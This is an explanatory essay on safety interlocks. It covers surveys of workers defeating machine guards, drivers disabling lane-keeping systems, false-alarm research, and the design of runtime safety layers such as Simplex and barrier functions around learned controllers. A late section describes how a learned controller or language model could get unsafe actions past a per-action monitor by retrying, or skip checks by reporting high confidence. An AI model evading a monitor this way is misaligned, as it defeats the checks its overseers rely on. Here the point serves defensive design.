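These figures are estimates, mostly by safety experts, and nobody checked them against a sample of factories. About 35% of the forms came from other people on the courses, such as managers and shop-floor staff. The companies' own safety specialists gave a significantly lower figure of just under a third. They probably know their factories best, but they are also the people from whom a worker would most want to hide a disabled device.

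The later survey also relied on estimates. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports 839 responses to a questionnaire that took less than five minutes. The organisers promoted the questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media, so the respondents were volunteers. People who worry about safeguards being defeated may have been more likely to answer.

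| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards defeated | Share of machines with defeated safeguards |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two surveys covered different industries and asked about different things, so the table's figures of 37% and 27% are not evidence of a decline. In the later survey, respondents from wood and metal firms estimated that guards were defeated on 39.6% of machines. Even that could be consistent with an improvement, because a machine with five guards counts as defeated if only one of them is. Most respondents (57.3%) thought defeats had become rarer over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought they had become more common. Individual estimates varied widely, so the averages are less precise than the decimal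 places suggest.

The best-known number connected with the survey is even less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year to the survey. But the survey asked only whether a defeat had ever led to an accident, so it could not have produced an annual total by itself. The figure is also older than the survey. Apfeld (2011), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a set of slides with the same title as the 2006 report, gives 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for 2008, without showing where these numbers came from.

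DGUV's guidance document *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) more cautiously estimates that there are probably several thousand such accidents a year. It bases this on experts' opinion that defeats cause a little over a quarter of machine accidents. But the insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents from 1996 to 2000, and a quarter of these would be more than 30,000 a year. Machine accidents may have become less common since then, but 10,000 is best treated as a rough guess.

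### Why operators defeat machine guards

The other half of the 2006 study is more informative about reasons. Whenever inspectors found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, or a worker pointed one out, they filled in a longer questionnaire, ideally together with the operator. These questionnaires covered 202 machines. Every machine in the sample had a defeated safeguard, so it can't be used to estimate how common defeats are. It also probably over-represents visible defeats, such as a missing switch, compared with changes to software. But the questionnaires do record what operators said about a particular machine they were using.

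Most of these defeats were simple. On many machines, closing the guard door pushes a metal tongue into a switch, which then lets the machine run. An operator can put a spare tongue in the switch and work with the door open. Apfeld's slides show such a spare on a key ring. Defeats took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters needed no specially made or purchased tool. According to WA FACE's *Safety Interlocks Bypassed on Feller Bunchers* (2019), a hazard warning from Washington State, loggers commonly hold down the cab-door switch of a tree-felling machine with a cable tie.

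Most of the machines were less than ten years old when the inspectors saw them, as 58% dated from 1995 or later. Old equipment was therefore not the main explanation, and even a new safeguard can fit the work badly.

People most often disabled safety devices to save time or produce more. In the general questionnaire, 43% of the reasons given concerned faster work, higher output or pressure to perform, while only about 11% concerned ignorance or underestimation of the danger. Among operators of the 202 machines, about a quarter said that disabling the device sped up the work, and a similar share wanted a better view of what they were doing (although another chapter of the report puts this second figure at 12%).

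Both surveys found that people defeat safeguards mostly for jobs outside normal production. In the later one, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. These jobs often require watching a moving part closely, which a closed guard makes difficult. Someone setting up a lathe, for example, may need to see the tool approach the metal, but the machine will not move until the door is shut.

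Apfeld and colleagues report that about 30% to 40% of the machines whose safeguards people had defeated for set-up or automatic operation offered no safe way to do the job. Banning the defeat on those machines would in effect ban the work. The better remedy is to add another operating mode, such as one that lets the machine run slowly with the door open while the operator holds down an enabling switch. About 13% of the people who answered the longer questionnaire asked for a new mode of this kind.

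This is a reasonable excuse for opening the guard during set-up, but not for leaving it disabled afterwards. In more than two thirds of cases where operators had defeated a safeguard for a special task, they left it defeated for automatic production too. A job that takes ten minutes a month can therefore remove the protection for the whole month. Leaving a safeguard defeated also exposes people who had no part in the decision. About 5% of the operators did not know that their machine had a defeated safeguard.

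Newer designs don't always solve the problem, even with a safe mode. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, says that people also defeat safeguards on machines that have a safe mode, generally because the mode slows them down or blocks their view. So a manufacturer can meet the letter of a safety standard and still supply a machine that people will modify.

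How often people defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which get in the way less. But a light barrier cannot always replace a door, because it will not stop metal that flies out of the machine.

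On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the hazard from the defeats at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. Apfeld and colleagues think that long experience without an accident misleads operators, as the earlier start-ups may have misled those at Bayer.

The researchers assume that the inspectors' ratings are approximately correct, but inspectors may overestimate the risk because they see the injuries. The record of these machines gives the ratings some support. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though not all of these resulted from a defeated safety device.

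### Managers and manufacturers

In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company or in one they supervised, while 16.9% were sure that this had never happened. DGUV treats a manager's knowledge as tolerance. Where managers tolerated defeats, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported that a defeat had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere.

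Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a DGUV information sheet on the survey, calls the link statistically significant and concludes that managers are the best protection until better safeguards are available everywhere. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Managers are more likely to come across a defeated safeguard in a factory that has many of them. They will also learn of some defeated safeguards only because an accident has happened.

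The survey's design could exaggerate the link further. Some respondents were outside consultants who answered for all the companies they supervised. A consultant with fifty clients is more likely than one with two to have encountered both a manager who knew about a defeat and an accident that followed from one, even if the managers had no influence. Company size might also explain the link. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 workers were more likely than those from large firms to report that a manager knew (59.1% against 45%), and they estimated that a larger share of machines had defeated safeguards (37.1% against 23.1%).

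The operators' accounts are better evidence that managers matter. In the 2006 study, nearly 60% of those who answered about a defeated machine said their company tolerated defeats, and about 14% said it expected operators to carry them out. Training was also poor, since operators cleared stoppages themselves in 94% of cases but only 36% had been trained to do so. Thirty percent admitted that they sometimes hid a fault and dealt with it on their own.

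In 19 of the 202 cases, manufacturers' service staff had shown operators how to defeat the safeguard, and ten machines came with the means to do it, such as a key or code. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents said they had seen manufacturers' employees defeat safeguards at a customer's site, most often while installing or testing a machine.

DGUV's guidance describes how the defeating of guards can continue for years. A designer leaves out a mode for fault-finding, the buyer doesn't ask for one, and the operator defeats the guard. If nobody is hurt, the company tolerates this and never complains to the manufacturer, which then has no reason to change the next model. The 2006 study supports part of this account, because the owners of nearly a third of the machines had not complained about faults in the machines' safety design.

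The guidance mentions a fatal accident on a glass-grinding machine after someone had removed its light barrier. A German court convicted the company's management of grossly negligent killing for tolerating the removal.

Most safety professionals reject defeats in principle. In the later survey, 81.4% of respondents said that nobody should tolerate them, while 12.2% would accept them in exceptional circumstances. Some who wrote their own answers would allow a defeat if a risk assessment had identified other measures to protect the worker, which is close to the authorised bypass that CCPS would allow at start-up.

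### Scoring the incentive to defeat

If people defeat safeguards because it helps them work, a designer should be able to predict which ones they will defeat. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, developed a method for making this prediction, which is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes a free web application that guides users through the method.

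The assessor first lists the machine's operating modes and safeguards, and then every task that people carry out inside the area each safeguard protects. For each task, the assessor checks whether the selected operating mode permits it and whether somebody can do it without defeating the safeguard. If either check fails, DGUV considers the machine unsafe, whatever the rest of the assessment shows. The assessor then records what an operator would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as higher output or a better view, and rates the size of each benefit. The application uses these ratings to calculate the incentive to defeat each safeguard.

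On the lathe, opening the door during automatic production may bring no benefit, so the incentive to bypass the interlock is low. During set-up, the operator may be able to work with the door shut but see very little through a dirty window, so the incentive is high. The manufacturer could fit a better window or add a slow mode with the door open. If set-up were impossible with the door shut and there were no suitable mode for working with it open, the machine would fail the assessment at once.

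Assessing each task separately makes sense because one awkward job is enough to leave a safeguard permanently disabled. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes trials of a related tool with 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, and also reports that these incentives can vary enormously between activities.

The ratings are the weak point because they depend on the assessor's judgement. An engineer who has just designed a guard may underestimate how annoying it is. DGUV's guidance therefore recommends involving a future operator. A stricter test would be to score many machines and inspect them a year later to see whether the high-scoring machines were the ones whose safety devices people had defeated.

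### Counting what drivers switch off

The German surveys lack a direct count of disabled devices, but one exists for cars. Many cars warn the driver or steer gently when they start to drift out of their lane. These systems are not strictly interlocks, but drivers can disable them for similar reasons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, has checked the settings of cars brought to dealers for servicing.

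IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that lane systems were on in only 51% of 983 cars, while other crash-avoidance systems were on in at least 90%. In an earlier check of Hondas, lane warnings were on in a third of the cars and forward collision warnings were on in all but one. The same drivers often kept one safety system on and switched off another, so a general dislike of safety technology can't explain why lane systems were switched off more often.

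Ian Reagan, who led the 2017 study, said that lane alerts can go off fairly often in ordinary driving "even when there is no imminent danger". The type of alert also made some difference, with drivers leaving on 54% of the systems that vibrated and 46% of those that beeped. In the Volvo XC90, drivers had to go through several menu steps to turn the lane system off, and 86% left it on. Volvo buyers may care more about safety than most, so the menu probably isn't the only reason.

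Seven years later, IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found lane systems switched on in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars in the Washington, D.C., area. By then, carmakers had replaced many of the beeps with vibration, and many had moved the off switch from a button to a menu. Almost all the newer systems could also steer the car back, whereas the most common type in the earlier study only gave warnings. These changes came at about the same time, and drivers had also had longer to get used to the technology, so the counts can't show which factor mattered most.

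For interlocks, it matters whether a design removes a reason to disable the device, as a less annoying alert does, or only makes disabling it more trouble, as a hidden switch does. The higher figure for front crash prevention, 96%, is also partly an effect of design, because drivers cannot turn the system off in many new cars.

The results for speed warnings suggest that even correct alarms can annoy people. Drivers had visual warnings switched on in 71% of cars, but audible ones in only 14%. Both kinds respond to a driver exceeding the speed limit, and both are usually correct unless the car has misread a sign. Some of the gap may come from factory settings, since IIHS suggests that carmakers could increase use by delivering cars with the warnings enabled. But a gap this large suggests that many drivers don't want to hear an alert when they speed.

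Switching a safety system off measurably reduces its benefit. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with lane departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds, a smaller reduction than earlier studies had found. Jessica Cicchino, an IIHS researcher, estimated that the reduction would have matched those studies if drivers had always left the warning on.

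### What false alarms do to people

None of the categories of reasons in the 2006 study concerns false alarms, partly because of the equipment. When a guard door opens and its switch stops the machine, the switch is working correctly, but the operator wants the door open. A flow or temperature sensor, however, can signal a hazard that doesn't exist. Psychologists have studied how people react to false alarms mainly in laboratories, where they can change the rate and keep everything else the same.

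The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the problem well known in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, he told volunteers they were about to receive an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. Their physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But a calmer volunteer might still act on a warning, so these experiments do not show how often people would ignore one.

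Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how people respond to alarms that are sometimes false in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Participants worked on one task while alarms called them away to another, and the share of true alarms differed between groups. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, so if half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

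Matching is a bad strategy, though a natural one. Suppose a quarter of alarms are real and the operator can't tell which. If he responds to a quarter of them, he will ignore three quarters of the real emergencies. Under the earlier rule for comparing harms, he should respond to all of these identical alarms or to none. The 10% of participants who went to one extreme were therefore using the right kind of rule, even if some of them chose the wrong extreme. Matching would be dangerous with a furnace interlock, because most trips may be false simply because real emergencies are rare, and the operator would then ignore most of the real ones.

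Engineers often have to trade false alarms against missed hazards, so it matters which mistake does more damage to the operator's behaviour. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley examined this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), which distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed hazards to reduce reliance.

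Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated alarm. Missed hazards reduced only their reliance (trusting the alarm when it was silent), as expected. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when the alarm sounded), and harmed overall performance more than misses did. False alarms are easy to notice, which may be why they damage trust in the whole system. A more sensitive sensor may therefore add less safety than intended, because people pay less attention to it. Because of this problem, engineers working on automatic collision avoidance for fighter aircraft made a low nuisance rate a basic requirement.

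These experiments isolate the effect of false alarms, which the German surveys cannot do, but they leave out most of what the German operators complained about. The students had no production target to meet and no manager who preferred the alarm to stay quiet, and nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. The researchers also measured whether people responded to an alarm, not whether they would disable it. Better sensors alone might therefore not stop workers from wedging guard doors open.

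The effect may also be weaker among experienced people doing real work. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in American air traffic control, where a system warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. They analysed 495 of these alerts, using the aircraft's recorded tracks to decide which were false and how the controllers had reacted. About 45% were false.

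Controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or reacting more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The researchers concluded that the false alerts had not produced a "cry wolf" effect, and that the system's calculations did not need substantial changes.

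This is only one study, and the researchers could not randomly assign controllers to centres, so it doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. The most likely explanation is that controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, while the students had much less information.

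## Theory: a simple safety layer around a learned controller

People can't check a learned controller's commands the way those air traffic controllers checked alerts, because a learned controller may issue ten or more commands a second. So it must either be reliable enough to run unchecked or have an automatic check. Showing that a controller is reliable enough for an airliner would take an extraordinary amount of testing.

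### Why testing is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take. They set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single system that just met the target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

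Waiting for one failure is also a crude test. If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, its probability of running for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which drops to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 30 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the target.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. Between the first repair and the sixth, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

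Testing can't show that several versions of a program fail independently, either. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. A tester who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at about 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

These problems affect all software. Learned controllers are also unpredictable in unfamiliar situations. Moreover, retraining one produces a new controller, so hours spent testing the old one provide little evidence about the new one.

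Testing works much better for modest reliability targets and for systems that rarely have to act. An interlock that faces one demand a year needs to work on that demand, not for billions of hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think that realistic random tests can support a probability of failure on demand as low as about 1 in 10,000. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases, but not all. He warns that standards are unlikely to require such measurements because they aren't always possible, so engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

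### One complex channel and one simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. It might have no design faults, which nobody could plausibly claim about the primary system.

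Littlewood and Rushby showed how to use that possibility in a calculation. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then:

$$P(\text{both channels fail}) \le p_A \times p_B = 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$$

The two together would miss at most one emergency in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the complex channel alone.

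A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. They can multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, because a fault somewhere in the simple channel does not change the probability that the complex channel fails on a particular demand.

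The same step would be wrong for two complex channels, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The bound of 1 in 100,000 rests on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself.
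- The safety requirement that defines a failure is correct.
- Hardware breakdowns are rare enough to leave out, or the engineers count them separately.
- The assessors know both probabilities, or at least have no doubt that applies to both channels at once.

The last of these is the hardest to meet, because the two channels may share a sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for shared causes and suggest setting it to $10^{-5}$. This doubles the total to about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one missed emergency in 50,000. Even if $p_A$ and $p_B$ were both 1 in 10,000, the total would stay just above $10^{-5}$. As with the beta factor, shared causes limit how much a second channel can reduce the risk.

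The 1-in-100 figure is the probability that the simple channel can fail because of a design fault, not how often it fails. Suppose 100 plants each had a separately designed simple channel. About 99 of those channels would never fail from a design fault. The other might add no protection, in which case its plant would miss one emergency in 1,000. The bound is an average over all 100 plants, and an operator can't know which kind of channel his plant has.

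The figure is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a very simple design with a mathematical proof and no failures in testing, but they admit nobody has experience estimating such probabilities. If the channel fails even once in the final tests, it is not perfect and the engineers have to replace it.

Unlike a reactor's protection system, which acts only in an emergency, a learned controller acts all the time. For continuous control, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a complex controller paired with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the controller breaks a safety requirement. If the controller breaks one once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a relevant fault, undetected failures happen at most once in 10 million hours, plus any caused by parts the two share.

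This is encouraging, but it depends on the controller's failure rate. In a situation unlike its training, a learned controller might fail every time, and then only the monitor would provide protection. The monitor also adds false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of false alarms by the loss each one causes, just as they do for missed failures, so a monitor that is worthwhile in a factory may be a bad idea in flight.

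### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a practical version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

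*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

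It is harder to check a command to a machine, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the right one. But the monitor only has to check whether the backup controller could still recover afterwards. The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region. In a Simplex system with a learned controller, the following happens in every cycle:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
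2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The runtime monitor predicts where the command would take the machine by the next cycle, allowing for errors in the measurements and in its model.
4. Under the switching rule, the machine carries out the command if every predicted state lies inside the recoverable region. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.
5. Under the return rule, the backup controller stays in charge until the machine has been well inside the recoverable region for a set time. Then the learned controller resumes.

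The safety argument works by induction and doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The machine starts inside the recoverable region. Any command that passes the check leaves the machine inside that region at the next cycle, and if a command doesn't pass, the backup controller takes over while recovery is still possible. So the machine never reaches a state from which the backup can't recover it.

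The recoverable region is usually the hardest part to get right. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) explains that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the system switch to a backup controller too early. Its design calculates regions for different conditions in advance, then selects the right one during operation. It also has several backup controllers, because one may recover from states that another can't.

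Recovery may also need to meet a deadline. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize many designs for guaranteeing only that the backup will eventually return the machine to normal operation. They design backup controllers to do so within a set time, from as large a region as possible.

Sha lists three things for engineers to verify. Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works despite any fault the engineers have planned for. The Therac-25's interlock, which cut off the beam too late, would have failed the timing requirement.

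Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight software and a secondary controller based on the 747's older, simpler control rules. Those rules had been in use for over 25 years, so "simple" here partly means well understood. Sha says the normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle, so that the aircraft benefits from both.

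### A car approaching an obstacle

A car driving towards a stationary obstacle is a good example because its backup controller can just brake. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s every second. It travels 4 m before the brakes act and another $20^2/(2 \times 6) = 33.3$ m while stopping, or 37.3 m altogether.

If the monitor switched to the backup at exactly 37.3 m, any error would cause a collision. The sensor might report the obstacle as 3 m further away than it is. The monitor also checks only once every 0.1 seconds, and the car moves 2 m between checks.

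| What the monitor allows for | Extra distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake response, 0.2 s | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 37.3 m |
| Range error | 3.0 m | 40.3 m |
| Monitor cycle, 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 42.3 m |

Each margin makes the car safer but also makes it brake when it doesn't need to. At other speeds, the switching distance with all the margins is

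$$D(v) = 0.3v + \frac{v^2}{12} + 3$$

in metres. Suppose that the learned controller plans to stop gently 2 m behind a queue, slowing by 3 m/s every second. Without the last two margins, the layer would not intervene. With them, it would apply the emergency brakes when the car had slowed to 5.7 m/s, 7.4 m from the queue. This would happen every time the car made such a stop. It is a spurious trip, even though the sensor and the monitor are working exactly as designed.

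The engineers could fit a better range sensor or have the learned controller stop further back. Removing the margin would be unsafe. But as the surveys of factories and drivers showed, people will want to switch off a device that interferes with normal work.

The rule for handing back control also matters. Suppose that the layer does so as soon as the car's distance from the obstacle exceeds $D(v)$. If the layer took over at 42.3 m, this would happen when the car had slowed to about 6.7 m/s and was 8.7 m from the obstacle. If the learned controller had failed to detect the obstacle, it would then accelerate and trigger the brakes again, so the car would approach the obstacle in a series of jerks. A better rule would be to keep braking until the car has stopped, and perhaps until the path is clear.

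### Changing commands instead of switching controllers

Simplex replaces the learned controller entirely, at least temporarily. A safety layer can also leave that controller running and change only its dangerous commands.

Shielding does this for systems with a limited number of states and actions, such as a warehouse robot that moves between squares on a grid. Before the robot starts work, a program lists dangerous states, beginning with collisions. It then adds any state in which every available action might lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until no more states qualify. During operation, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a listed state, or replaces it with an allowed one. The shield can therefore stop the robot from entering a dead end several moves before it would collide.

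A car's speed and position vary continuously, so there are too many states to list. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula whose value is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The layer limits how fast that value may fall as the car approaches the boundary, and at least one available command must always keep the fall within that limit. If the formula is valid, a car that starts in the safe region stays there, a property called forward invariance.

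The car shows how this works. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. Leaving out the delays and the sensor error, the distance to spare after full braking is $h = d - v^2/12$. A possible rule is that $h$ may shrink each second by no more than its current value:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a \le 6\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

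At 20 m/s with 30 m to spare, the car may accelerate by up to 3 m/s². With 20 m to spare, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 m, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 6 m/s².

The layer then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. With 10 m to spare, it would change a request for gentle acceleration into braking at 3 m/s², but it would leave a request to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. This is smoother than Simplex, which does nothing until the switching distance and then brakes hard.

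This smoothness has drawbacks. Adhikary and Dey point out that a suitable barrier function is, in general, very hard to find. Jäger and colleagues add that on complicated machines, the layer may not calculate the new command in time. Two safety rules may also conflict and leave no permitted command, as when one requires braking for a car ahead and another forbids braking hard on ice. Near the boundary, the layer may start and stop intervening many times a second, which wears out the machinery.

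Another approach blends the two controllers' commands, giving more weight to the backup as danger approaches. Blending can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

Jäger and colleagues conclude that Simplex suits small onboard computers best. They were arguing for their own design, but their point about computing time seems right, since checking whether a state lies in a precalculated region is much quicker than solving a new optimisation problem every cycle.

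### Does the guarantee hold for any controller?

A safety layer is attractive because it could let engineers retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines exactly when this is true, using proofs and no experiments. The paper calls the controller a "generator" because anything that proposes actions could fill the role, including a language model.

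They found that a common way of checking commands does not give such a guarantee. Suppose that a layer tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the controller may try again after each rejection, and all its proposals happen to be dangerous, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

after $k$ independent attempts. This is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, because ordinary retrying is enough. If the mistakes are not independent, the figure for ten attempts could be as high as 50% or as low as 5%.

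To prevent this, the layer has to work out the whole set of actions it would accept, and that set must contain no dangerous ones. Then it doesn't matter how many times the controller tries or how it chooses. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to keep any controller from getting a dangerous proposal accepted, except with a stated small probability. An action is "dangerous" here if the layer could no longer rely on the backup after taking it, even if no accident follows.

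To guarantee the safety of the whole system, they add two conditions. The controller must have no other way to send commands to the machine, and engineers must have verified the backup in advance. The probability of breaking the safety requirement is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the layer's estimated range. Each $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that, at step $t$, the layer accepts an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. The last term, $\eta$, covers the remaining doubt about the backup and the design. The formula has no term for the controller. If the layer calculates its set of actions with a correct fixed rule instead of random sampling, the $\varepsilon_t$ terms disappear.

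The car's stopping-distance rule fails this test. It switches at 42.3 m and assumes the car holds its speed between checks. Suppose the obstacle appears to be 42.4 m away but is really 39.4 m away, and the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. By then the car is doing 20.3 m/s, and the layer brakes about a metre too late. The car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A more cautious controller would never have revealed the flaw, so passing a test with one controller is weak evidence that the layer is safe with another. Allowing for the car's strongest possible acceleration fixes this and moves the switching distance to 43.4 m. Alternatively, the monitor could check the result of each proposed command, as the Simplex rule requires.

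A guarantee can also fail because the controller can influence whether the safety layer checks its actions. Wan and colleagues give the example of a layer that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A badly trained controller could report high confidence all the time and so bypass the check permanently. The same problem would arise if engineers let the controller switch off the monitor in unusual conditions, because the controller is most likely to be wrong then.

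The claim is therefore true only under strict conditions, and the guarantee covers only the safety requirement that the engineers wrote down. A car whose safety layer prevents it from hitting anything in front could still brake so often that other drivers hit it from behind. A system with a sound safety layer but a poor controller would also still perform poorly, because the backup would be in charge much of the time.

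### When the sensors are wrong

A safety layer can act only on the information it receives, and on a car that information may come from the same camera software the learned controller uses. If that software misses a pedestrian, the controller doesn't slow down and the monitor doesn't intervene. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that errors in learned perception carry over into the description of the world that a safety layer uses. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, this is a shared cause. If the shared software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, even a perfect monitor can't reduce that rate.

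One reply is to give the layer its own simple sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. This works well for solid obstacles, but no simple sensor can tell whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Zheng and colleagues also want perception software to report "unknown" when its output is uncertain or when conditions are outside those it was designed for. The layer can then respond by slowing the vehicle. This helps only if the software can detect its own uncertainty, and a learned system may assign high confidence to a wrong output.

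Wan and colleagues prove a limit that no layer can escape. Imagine that in fog, a clear road and a road with a stopped lorry produce similar sensor readings. Let $\delta$ measure how different the two sets of readings are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the layer lets the car drive on when the lorry is there, and $\beta$ the chance that it stops the car when the road is clear. Then:

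$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3 and the layer may miss only 1% of lorries, it has to stop the car on at least 69% of clear roads. This is the trade-off between dangerous failures and spurious trips, and a better algorithm can't remove it here. The designers could instead fit a better sensor, keep the car off roads where lorries might be standing, or make it drive slowly enough to be safe in either case, as careful drivers do in fog.

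The layer also has to allow for errors in all its measurements together. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a layer tracks 13 quantities with independent errors, each within its margin of error 95% of the time, all 13 are within their margins only 51% of the time. An engineer who checks each sensor separately could easily think the layer is much safer than it is.

### When the model is wrong

The monitor uses a model of the machine to make predictions, and Adhikary and Dey note that real machines depart from their models through wear and unexpected interactions between parts. The stopping-distance example assumes that the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. On a wet road they might slow it by only 4 m/s every second, and the car would then need 54 m to stop instead of 37.3 m. Even with a perfect range reading, a layer that switched at 42.3 m would let the car hit the obstacle at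 nearly 10 m/s.

Engineers can plan for the worst road they expect, but then the car will brake much too early on dry days. A better layer would estimate the grip from recent braking and use the worst case when it had no good estimate, but it would also be more complicated. Littlewood and Rushby's bound relies on one channel being simple enough to have a good chance of containing no faults, and each refinement weakens the case for that.

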